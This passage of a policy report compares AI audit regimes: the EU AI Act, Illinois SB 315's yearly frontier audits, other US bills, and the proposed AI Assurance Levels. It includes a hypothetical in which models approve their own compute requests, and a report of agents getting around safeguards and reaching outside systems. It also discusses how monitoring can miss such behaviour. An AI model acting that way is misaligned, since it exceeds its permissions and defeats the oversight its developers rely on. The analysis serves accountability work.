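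1. **Classification.** Hiring is on the Annex III list. A provider may decide that a listed system isn't high-risk because it performs only a narrow task, but this exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, as a CV ranker does.
2. **Risk management.** This is the best chance to find the conflict. Age discrimination is an obvious risk to fundamental rights, so the firm has to consider it. If staff run complete CVs from applicants of different ages through the finished product, the problem shows up quickly. If they test the date filter and the experience counter separately, both pass.
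3. **Quality management.** A colleague who reviews the test plan might ask why nobody tested the two components together. Many small firms may follow a simplified version of some of these procedures.
4. **Internal control.** The firm compares its own file with the Act's requirements. Someone who didn't write the tests may notice the gap, but that person still works for the firm.
5. **Sale.** The firm signs the declaration, applies the CE mark and enters the tool in an EU database.

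After the sale, the firm should monitor how the tool ranks applicants of different ages and how often recruiters overrule it. This could be difficult because employers hold the data and may not record age. If the firm learns that the tool has caused a breach of discrimination law, it may have to report a serious incident, normally within 15 days. Repairing the tool may require a new conformity assessment, which the firm would again carry out itself.

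The Act does reasonably well here on the first three of the five questions. It covers the tool and requires testing, and the test comes before the harm. It falls short on the fourth because no outside auditor is there to find the gap. The main outside pressure is the threat of investigation, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching these duties (smaller companies face the lower of the two amounts). A regulator would usually need a complaint or an incident to know where to look.

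### Face recognition that a notified body assesses

Suppose a football stadium buys a face-recognition system to spot banned fans at the gates. The vendor has set it to raise an alert even for a weak resemblance, so that it misses few banned fans. Under the Act, nobody may act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it. On a quiet test day, two stewards examine each alert carefully. When 40,000 people arrive in an hour, the sensitive setting produces more alerts than the stewards can examine carefully, so they confirm them at a glance.

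The vendor could find this before sale by testing the system with a realistic crowd. The notified body could then check for it by asking how many alerts the stewards would face on a full match day and, if the file had no answer, demanding a test or running one. This is an advantage over the hiring tool's route. But the notified body assesses the vendor's product, and the stadium decides how many stewards to hire. The notified body could probably secure, at most, an instruction telling buyers how many alerts one pair of stewards can handle.

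Once the system is running, the vendor needs to track false matches, how often stewards reject an alert, and how long they take. If stewards almost never reject alerts on busy days, they have probably stopped checking. The data should exist, because the Act requires such systems to log each period of use, the images that led to a match, and who verified the result. The notified body returns to audit the vendor's quality management system and may test the product again. The certificate lasts at most four years.

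The provider normally chooses and pays its notified body, so this is another case of the auditee-pays model. The Omnibus makes an exception for systems built on the provider's own general-purpose AI model, most of which now fall under the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the provider applies to the Commission, which assigns a notified body to do the work on its behalf. The provider still pays, but it has less opportunity to look for a lenient assessor.

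### When the duties apply, and who will do the assessments

None of these high-risk rules applies to the two vendors yet. The Omnibus postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It cites late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons.

Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. For example, if the vendor lawfully sells one copy of its hiring tool before December 2027, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without any assessment. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Software vendors update their products often, so many will lose the exemption fairly soon, but the exemption also gives them a reason to describe each update as minor.

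The supply of notified bodies is another constraint, and the Omnibus includes several workarounds for it. Bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may assess the AI in those products for 18 months from 27 July 2026, if national authorities have checked certain qualifications. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Where the product law allows it, a single application can cover both that law and the AI Act. A new annex sorts AI systems by use and by technology so that a body's designation matches what it is competent to assess. The annex has a category for emerging technologies, which includes AI agents.

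These workarounds do little for biometrics, because no older product law covers face recognition as such, which leaves no existing notified bodies to draw on. A shortage would also make it harder for the Commission to extend outside assessment to hiring tools, since it has to take capacity into account first.

### What the Code of Practice asks of general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules, already in force, for general-purpose AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the AI Office began enforcing them on August 2. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks such as loss of human control, and report serious incidents, but the Act doesn't require them to hire an outside auditor.

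The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show how they will comply. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test their most capable models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early for evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

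After release, signatories keep gathering information about what the model can do and how people use it. The Code suggests user feedback, bug bounties, anonymous reporting channels and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. Signatories also give some independent evaluators free access to the released model, to its written reasoning where available, and to a version with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings, if the evaluators follow certain rules. For their most capable models, signatories generally update their risk report to the AI Office at least every six months.

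These terms are better than most outside evaluators have had. The evaluators can access the model after release and publish what they find, which helps address the risk that a favourable test result goes out of date. But they test only the model's behaviour. The Code doesn't require an outsider to check whether the company's own monitoring works or whether anyone acts on the results.

Companies decide internally who is responsible for responding. Signatories to the EU GPAI Code of Practice must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance about it. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published more than a year after the Code by DG CNECT, the Commission department for digital policy, identifies this as the part of the commitment that most needs clarification and supplies a detailed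 checklist.

Signing has limited legal effect. European Parliament Research notes that only harmonised standards can bring a presumption of conformity, and that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. Companies can decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, or sign in part. xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show the AI Office in some other way that they do.

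### The breast implants that passed inspection

Requiring more outside assessments would not by itself guarantee that assessors find faults. The best-known European failure involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants. EU law required a notified body to assess its implants, and PIP used TÜV Rheinland, a large German certification firm. TÜV Rheinland approved the design and the quality system, and visited the company eight times over about ten years, always with advance notice.

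For much of that time, PIP was filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Staff hid the evidence before the inspectors came. French regulators discovered the fraud in March 2010, when they inspected the factory after surgeons reported an unusually high number of ruptures. By then, an estimated 300,000 to 400,000 women worldwide had PIP implants. In 2013, a French court sentenced the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

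Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that the firm would have uncovered the fraud if it had looked at delivery notes and invoices, because PIP could not have filled all its implants with the small amount of approved gel it bought. In February 2017, the EU Court of Justice ruled in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (C-219/15) that, under the device law of the time, a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect the manufacturer's business records. It did have to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not comply. The court left the conditions for liability to national law. German judges rejected Schmitt's claim. In 2021, a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case brought by other women.

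An invoice would have been enough to raise suspicion of PIP's fraud, although TÜV Rheinland could fairly reply that PIP had deceived it too and that an auditor can't detect every fraud. The assessment covered the right factory and came early enough. The weak point was the criterion, because the law allowed inspectors to judge the quality system without opening an implant.

The EU tightened its medical device rules in stages. In 2013 the Commission strengthened the supervision of notified bodies and recommended unannounced audits at least every three years. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which began to apply in 2021, made unannounced audits compulsory at least once every five years, on top of yearly surveillance. During these audits, the notified body must normally test a sample of devices against the technical documentation. The regulation also generally limits a lead auditor to three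 years in a row with the same manufacturer. In 2023 the EU gave many older devices until 2027 or 2028 to get new certificates under the regulation, partly because notified bodies couldn't handle the applications in time.

The AI Act's rules for notified bodies are closer to the device law that PIP exploited. Annex VII requires periodic audits but doesn't set their frequency or require any to be unannounced, and it allows the notified body to retest a certified system but doesn't require it to. A vendor can replace the model in a face-recognition system far more easily than PIP could replace its gel, and can do so without any visible change to the quality manual. AI in a medical device will get unannounced audits because device law also applies to it, but face recognition at a stadium gate will get them only if the notified body decides to carry them out.

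## Illinois: yearly outside audits of the largest AI developers

Illinois will require the largest AI developers to have an outside auditor check their compliance every year, whether or not they are about to release a model, whereas in the EU an outside assessor may examine an AI product before sale. The requirement comes from the Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The act also requires these developers to publish a frontier AI framework, which is a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from their most capable models.

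Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting risk management towards proving that it works in practice. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later, so there are no Illinois audits to study yet.

### Which developers and which risks

The audit applies to a "large frontier developer", which must meet two tests. It must have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Together with its affiliates, it must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The definition probably covers a handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A hospital that runs a chatbot built on one of their models has no duties under the Act. A start-up that trains a very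 large model but sells little has only some lighter duties, such as reporting incidents.

The Act covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The Act therefore does not cover a hiring tool that treats older applicants unfairly, however many people it affects.

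### What the framework must address

The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics. Several concern dangerous capabilities: how the developer decides whether a capability could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces the risk, and how it uses outside parties to assess the danger and the safeguards. Others concern security and management, such as protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), responding to safety incidents, drawing on recognised standards, updating the framework and making sure staff carry it out.

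The remaining two topics come closest to continuous monitoring and the search for conflicts. The developer must explain how it reviews whether its safeguards are adequate when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Internal use matters because a developer can run a new model long before releasing it to customers.

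However, the Act sets no minimum standard for any of the ten topics. A developer has to describe its approach to each one and then follow it. The Act doesn't require continuous monitoring or tests of how a model's safeguards work together.

After publishing its framework, the developer must review it every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

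### How the audit works

The auditor checks compliance with "the requirements of this Section", and law firms describe its scope differently. Skadden describes an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations in general, while DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) and Wilson Sonsini describe an audit of the framework requirements. The narrower reading fits the text better because "this Section" is Section 10, which contains the framework duties, the release reports, the internal-use summaries and a ban on false statements. The duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours is in Section 15, and whistleblower protections are in Section 20.

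Skadden's reading has some support elsewhere in the Act. A developer can comply by following an equivalent federal law, but only if that law requires audits of both risk assessment and incident reporting, on terms at least as strict as Illinois's. This suggests that some legislators thought the Illinois audit covered incident reports too. Under the narrower reading, an auditor would still examine how the developer handles incidents, because the framework has to address incident handling, but might not check whether the developer reported an incident on time.

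Developers pay their own auditors in Illinois too, with two restrictions. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The Illinois General Assembly didn't define "financial interest". It also didn't require developers to change auditors after a set number of years, so an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to judge the developer favorably.

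The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". No state body has to license or inspect the auditor, and the Act contains no penalty for a careless audit.

The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The Act mentions only "materials", so it is less clear that an auditor can insist on interviewing engineers or trying out a monitoring system.

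The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements to how the developer ensures compliance. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. The auditor lists the people involved, any conflicts of interest, the method, and the kinds of information reviewed. The lead auditor signs the report.

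Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It can redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. The attorney general might get it through a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue.

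Redaction could hide the most useful findings. If an auditor discovers that a developer's monitoring misses a certain kind of behaviour, publishing the details could help an attacker, so the developer would have a legitimate reason to redact them. Regulators would then see only that the auditor had found some weakness.

A developer that skips the audit, makes a false statement about its framework or fails to follow the framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can bring a case. A $3 million penalty is about 0.6% of a year's revenue for a developer just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. Ignoring an auditor's recommendation is not itself a violation.

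### Two developers that both pass

Harbor and Juniper are two hypothetical developers. Each uses its newest model to run overnight jobs on its own computers, and an employee is supposed to approve any request for extra computing power.

Harbor promises in its framework that software will check every action the model takes and that an engineer will respond to alerts at any hour. Juniper promises in its own that a committee will review a sample of the model's activity logs every quarter. At Harbor, the auditor compares the duty roster with the alert records and finds that engineers responded each time. At Juniper, the auditor finds minutes from four meetings, each with a sample of logs attached. Both developers pass because they did what they promised.

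In February, both models start approving their own requests for computing power. Harbor's engineer gets an alert that night. Juniper complies with its framework throughout, even though its committee met in January and won't meet again until April, when its sample might not include the relevant logs.

Suppose two of Harbor's engineers leave and it has trouble replacing them, so nobody covers the night shift for six weeks. Harbor still monitors its model far more closely than Juniper does, but the auditor may have to report a material deviation, and the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. Harbor's lawyers would then have even more reason to suggest a less ambitious framework next year.

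Scott Wisor, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI, helped shape the bill. He acknowledges in WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) that a developer could do everything in its framework, have an evaluator confirm it, and still release something risky. He calls the Act "a huge step forward" and next wants outside evaluators to assess the risks directly.

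Vague promises are even harder to audit than weak ones. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, supports the Act but warns that several developers' existing frameworks contain statements such as "we may also solicit external expert input". No auditor could find a breach of that statement, because a developer that never asks an outside expert still complies with it.

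Several parts of the Act counteract this. Juniper must address internal use and the possibility that its model evades oversight, so it must at least write down that it relies on a quarterly meeting. Customers, journalists and its own staff can read that and compare it with Harbor's framework. If Harbor materially weakens its promise, it must publish a justification. If Juniper's chief executive tells customers that the company watches its model around the clock, the statement could be unlawful, because the Act bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

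The auditor's duty to assess internal controls may be the most important of these provisions, but DLA Piper notes that the Act doesn't define "internal controls". A bold auditor could report that a quarterly sample is a weak control over a model that works every night, while a cautious one could just confirm that the committee exists, has a senior chair and keeps minutes. The first few audits will probably set the pattern, since later auditors will look to them to see what is normal.

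So the audit should make developers more likely to do the monitoring they have promised, but it gives them much less reason to promise more. The same is true of conflicts between safeguards. Failing to test how safeguards work together is a breach only if the developer promised such a test, as with the lamp shop's test plan.

Timing limits the audit further. The Act doesn't link audits to model releases, so a developer can release several models between audits. It also sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, and the 30 days for publication start only when the developer receives the report.

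### What other states and Congress have done

Illinois is the only state that requires frontier developers to get an outside audit. Some other measures would require one if they became law, and others are meant to create a supply of competent auditors.

| Measure | Status | Outside audit required? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; audits start in 2028 | Yes, yearly |
| California SB 53 | In effect since January 2026 | No |
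| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | No; legislators dropped the requirement |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | No; they set up standards and a registry for auditors |
| Virginia HB 797 and SB 384 | Enacted 2026 | No; they order studies |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | It would be, by federally licensed verifiers |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026, not passed | It would be, with a deeper review for the largest developers |
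| Executive order of June 2026 | Issued | No; federal reviews are voluntary |

Most of the Illinois text comes from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a core template of definitions, thresholds and structure. All three require developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the RAISE Act as introduced required audits and California's AI policy working group had recommended them, but neither state's final law included an audit requirement. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights attributes the change in New York to months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

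*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment whose lead writer was Scott Singer, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Because developers have most of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence. Government bodies then verify their claims. The report concludes that California still needs to strengthen that verification.

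California began to regulate outside AI audits in September with two laws. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups to write standards for "independent verification organisations", outside bodies that assess AI systems. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and sets rules for their independence. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, it also bars unregistered auditors from offering or carrying out AI audits. Neither law requires developers to hire an outside assessor. But many of the largest developers are based in California, so firms that audit them there under the Illinois law may well have to register.

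Virginia is at an earlier stage. HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend a way to license AI auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. SB 384 orders a separate study of whether independent verification is feasible, including whether objective measures of AI risk exist yet.

The most ambitious proposal is federal. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. In July they introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which has two tiers. The lower tier resembles the Illinois audit and covers developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, so it would include some of the high-spending, low-revenue developers that Illinois leaves out.

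The upper tier covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending. They would have to retain a federally licensed verifier to judge whether their frameworks, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, including for models they use only internally. The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and could request access to staff, systems and documents. If Juniper were in this tier, its verifier would have to assess whether a quarterly review is adequate. Federal officials would also set minimum requirements for every framework.

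A verifier could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give verifiers a reason to report weaknesses, which might offset some of the pressure to please a client. Penalties would be much higher, at up to $1 million per violation per day. Harbor could face penalties of up to $42 million for its six weeks without a night shift.

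The bill's test for adequate safeguards is a weak point. Safeguards pass if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Verifiers would have to estimate both, and nobody has a reliable way to do that. A developer with a very useful model could also argue that the benefits justify a good deal of danger.

The bill went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In September, the regulatory news service MLex (2026) reported that it hadn't advanced. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

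Until Congress acts, federal oversight depends mostly on persuasion. The June executive order set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, and MLex reports that critics fault the administration for keeping the details private. Developers may be under more pressure than the word "voluntary" suggests. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reports that federal officials also intervened directly that month: they in effect limited how Anthropic could deploy its Mythos-class models, and they asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time.

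### The arguments over the mandate

SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate 52 to 5 and the House unanimously, according to the television station WAND. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. Its main opponents were trade associations, including NetChoice, TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), and the Trump administration, which opposes state regulation of AI developers in general.

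The trade associations' main objection was that competent auditors don't exist. NetChoice's *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act VETO REQUEST* (2026) argues that nobody has written the "generally accepted" standards the state requires for audits, and that the profession has no licences or agreed methods. TechNet complained that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements. CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) asked Illinois to study first, as Virginia and Connecticut were doing, whether credible auditors exist and what standards they would apply.

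They are right that frontier AI safety has no equivalent of the "generally accepted auditing standards" that professional bodies have published for financial audits. But NetChoice goes too far when it argues that the Act doesn't define what an audit should assess. The auditor compares the developer's conduct with Section 10 and with the developer's own framework. An auditor can check whether Juniper's committee met four times, for example, without a mature science of AI safety.

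The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights makes a similar reply, calling the audit relatively modest. It adds that auditors have until 2028 to prepare, that the law will encourage firms to develop the expertise, and that the state could publish non-binding guidance. The 2028 date is a weaker argument than it looks, since the EU allowed more time for its high-risk rules and still had to postpone them, partly because the standards were late. It is also unclear how many firms will specialise in a service that perhaps half a dozen companies must buy, and an auditor with so few possible clients would find it hard to lose one.

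The same problem would be worse for the deeper audits that some supporters want. In comments on OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that third-party audits and several other requirements rely on methods that don't exist yet. If so, the Illinois audit is feasible largely because it requires so little, and a shortage of competent assessors could affect the reviews in the FRONTIER Act's upper tier much more.

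California's laws are meant to supply the missing standards and auditors, but they have critics too. The software industry group BSA told MLex that California was creating a separate regime while national and international standards were still developing. A government that accepted both objections would not require audits until the infrastructure existed, or build the infrastructure until the standards existed, so it would have to wait for others to act first.

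NetChoice argues that compliance would divert money from AI capabilities and safety research, that start-ups would suffer most, and that investors and researchers would leave Illinois. The revenue threshold addresses most of the concern about start-ups. Leaving the state wouldn't help developers much, because the Act applies to large developers whose models operate in Illinois, wherever their offices are. Audits do cost money, but the amount depends on how thorough they are, which the Act leaves largely to the developer and the auditor.

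Differing state laws are so far less of a burden in practice than in principle. Illinois and New York require incident reports within 72 hours and California within 15 days, but a developer can meet all three deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. Only Illinois requires an audit, so developers don't face conflicting state audits. Illinois also lets developers comply through an equivalent federal law, if one is passed. Its legislators still hope to set the standard themselves. They estimate that California, New York and Illinois together make up about 40% of the US AI market, according to WTTW News.

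Congress could override the Illinois Act through federal pre-emption. The FRONTIER Act would block new state obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier developers. Its sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, names the Illinois Act among its targets. If the bill passed in that form, Illinois might never get its first audit. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, argues for uniform national standards over a "fifty-state patchwork". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, prefers a federal requirement because it could set consistent rules for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. That concern is reasonable because an auditor who sees a developer's unreleased work becomes a target for thieves.

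Critics worry that the FRONTIER Act would displace state laws without offering much in return. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill lacks a clause tying pre-emption to the new federal duties, so the ban on state laws could remain even if a court struck down the duties. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no route to report violations, whereas Illinois provides one.

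Support for a mandate comes most strongly from dissatisfaction with companies assessing themselves. MLex reports that policymakers grew more concerned after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had got around safeguards during cybersecurity tests and reached outside computer systems. The Illinois Act requires an outside auditor to make the assessment, but the developer still writes the framework it is audited against and hires the auditor. This may partly explain why two leading developers were comfortable supporting the Act. Companies that already publish frameworks have relatively little to fear from an audit of whether they follow them, and the Act imposes the same duty on competitors that would rather not publish one.

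## Audit depth and cost: the proposal for AI Assurance Levels

The Illinois Act specifies what auditors must check but provides little detail on how thoroughly they must check it. One auditor could read documents for three weeks and another could spend a year inside the company, and both could report that the developer had substantially complied. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper, proposes that every audit report state how much confidence it justifies, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

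Miles Brundage of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes the auditing of AI companies, led the work with more than 40 co-authors, who don't all endorse every claim in it. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would probably gain from greater demand for audits.

An AI Assurance Level describes confidence in an audit's findings, so a high level doesn't mean that the developer is safe. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

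### Why the proposal covers whole companies

An auditor can assess one system correctly but draw the wrong conclusion about the company that runs it. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this an abstraction error and describes four ways it can happen. For example, an auditor may examine a well-guarded public product while the company uses a riskier model internally. The company may also change the system after the audit, for instance by relaxing a filter, or protect its public product well but leave the model's weights easy to steal.

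Auditors miss conflicts when they assume that safe components make a safe system. For example, a model may refuse harmful requests in a chat window but still cause harm when other software lets it carry out a long series of actions. The proposal therefore calls for auditors to examine a company's models, computing hardware and decision-making together.

Under the proposal, auditors would also judge a company against regulations and industry best practices, as well as the company's own policies. An auditor could then report that four committee meetings a year are too few for Juniper, the hypothetical developer that passed its Illinois audit by holding them. But according to the proposal, nobody has yet agreed on detailed criteria for such judgements, so another auditor might accept four meetings as enough.

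### What each level can establish

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Time | Example of a justified conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; an overview of its safeguards; some internal information; key staff | Most of what the company says, including how it trained the model | A few weeks to a few months | Three weeks of testing revealed no reliable ability to help with novel cyberattacks |
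| AAL-2, moderate | Parts of the inner workings of key systems; samples of training and testing logs; full safety documents; past incidents; staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Months at least | The company's capability tests give the results it reported, and it followed its release procedure for this model |
| AAL-3, high | All models, including their weights; training data; live information on training and deployment; relevant internal messages; any relevant employee | That the monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several years | The company has carried out no secret training run above an agreed size |
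| AAL-4, very high | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records from the hardware and short-notice inspections of buildings | Very little, mainly that nobody has invented an unknown way to cheat | Continuous | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it has tried to evade them |

Harbor, the other hypothetical developer, promises that an engineer will respond to alerts about its model at any hour. At AAL-1, an auditor reads a description of the alert system and mostly accepts a manager's word that someone is always on duty. An AAL-2 auditor picks some nights from the logs, compares them with the duty roster and interviews the engineers. These checks would reveal the six weeks without a night shift if the sample included any of those nights. At AAL-3, the auditor sees the alerts as they arrive and notices the first one that nobody answers. An AAL-4 auditor also checks that Harbor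 isn't running the model on other computers that the alert software doesn't cover.

The lower two levels can catch mistakes and sloppiness but may miss fraud. An AAL-2 auditor, for example, could have missed a deception like PIP's. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, and the proposal suggests that this level may eventually be needed to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

According to the proposal, only AAL-1 was achievable in January 2026. It projects that AAL-2 would become feasible in the first half of 2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and standardising their methods. It gives early 2027 as a possible date for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, but describes both dates as uncertain and dependent on large investments starting soon. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced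 developers.

AAL-3 is difficult partly because an auditor needs to know that nothing important is missing. Someone can carry a model's weights out of a building on a USB stick, or turn off a safeguard with one small change. Reading more of the documents a company provides won't reveal either.

### Findings that expire

A finding about an AI system can become wrong within days. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes checking each part of a company as often as that part tends to change:

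- Auditors review slow-moving matters, such as management, security and safety culture, once or twice a year.
- A training run, a release or a serious incident triggers its own review.
- Software continuously checks the fastest-changing parts, such as a system's settings and its behaviour towards users, and raises an alert when they depart from what the auditor approved.

Each finding also lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system. If one of these changes materially, the finding is automatically flagged or downgraded until an auditor reviews it again. Similarly, an aviation organisation must apply to amend its certificate if changes it makes mean it no longer meets the certificate's requirements.

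Suppose an auditor approves Harbor's alert software in January. In March, Harbor gives its model a new tool for moving files, and the alert software can't read what the tool does. A yearly report would stay on Harbor's website until the following January, even though its main finding stopped being true in March. Under the proposal, an automated check would detect the new tool the same day and mark the finding as out of date. The auditor would then test the tool and the alert software together, the test most likely to expose the conflict.

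This design would also push operators towards continuous monitoring more directly than any instrument discussed so far. Harbor would have to keep current, machine-readable records of its settings and deployments for the automated checks. Its staff could use the same records, but someone at Harbor would still have to respond to the alerts.

Accountants have working rules for how large an error must be to affect a company's accounts, but nobody has agreed on an equivalent for deciding which changes to an AI system should cancel an audit finding. Customers will learn to ignore the warnings if every small update cancels a finding, but if only major releases do, Harbor's new tool may not count. Automated checks also detect changes only in what someone chose to measure. For example, stampr-AI, an early tool, checks from outside whether the model behind a service has changed, but it can't detect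 whether the night shift is still staffed.

### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), asked every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to the plan on its own and called on governments to require it of other developers.

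This is partly because a company's own reports are selective, however long they are. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) quotes Amodei admitting of Anthropic's reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that a team from METR had begun work. It said it was also using SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. The six METR employees have Anthropic equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

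METR's first results came out on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The work resembles an AAL-2 audit in length and access, but it focused on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

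In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document, where it said the overall figure plausibly exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Without METR's deeper access, an outsider reading the public version would have had much less reason to suspect this.

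METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, however, that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check it. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state which of them depended on redacted evidence.

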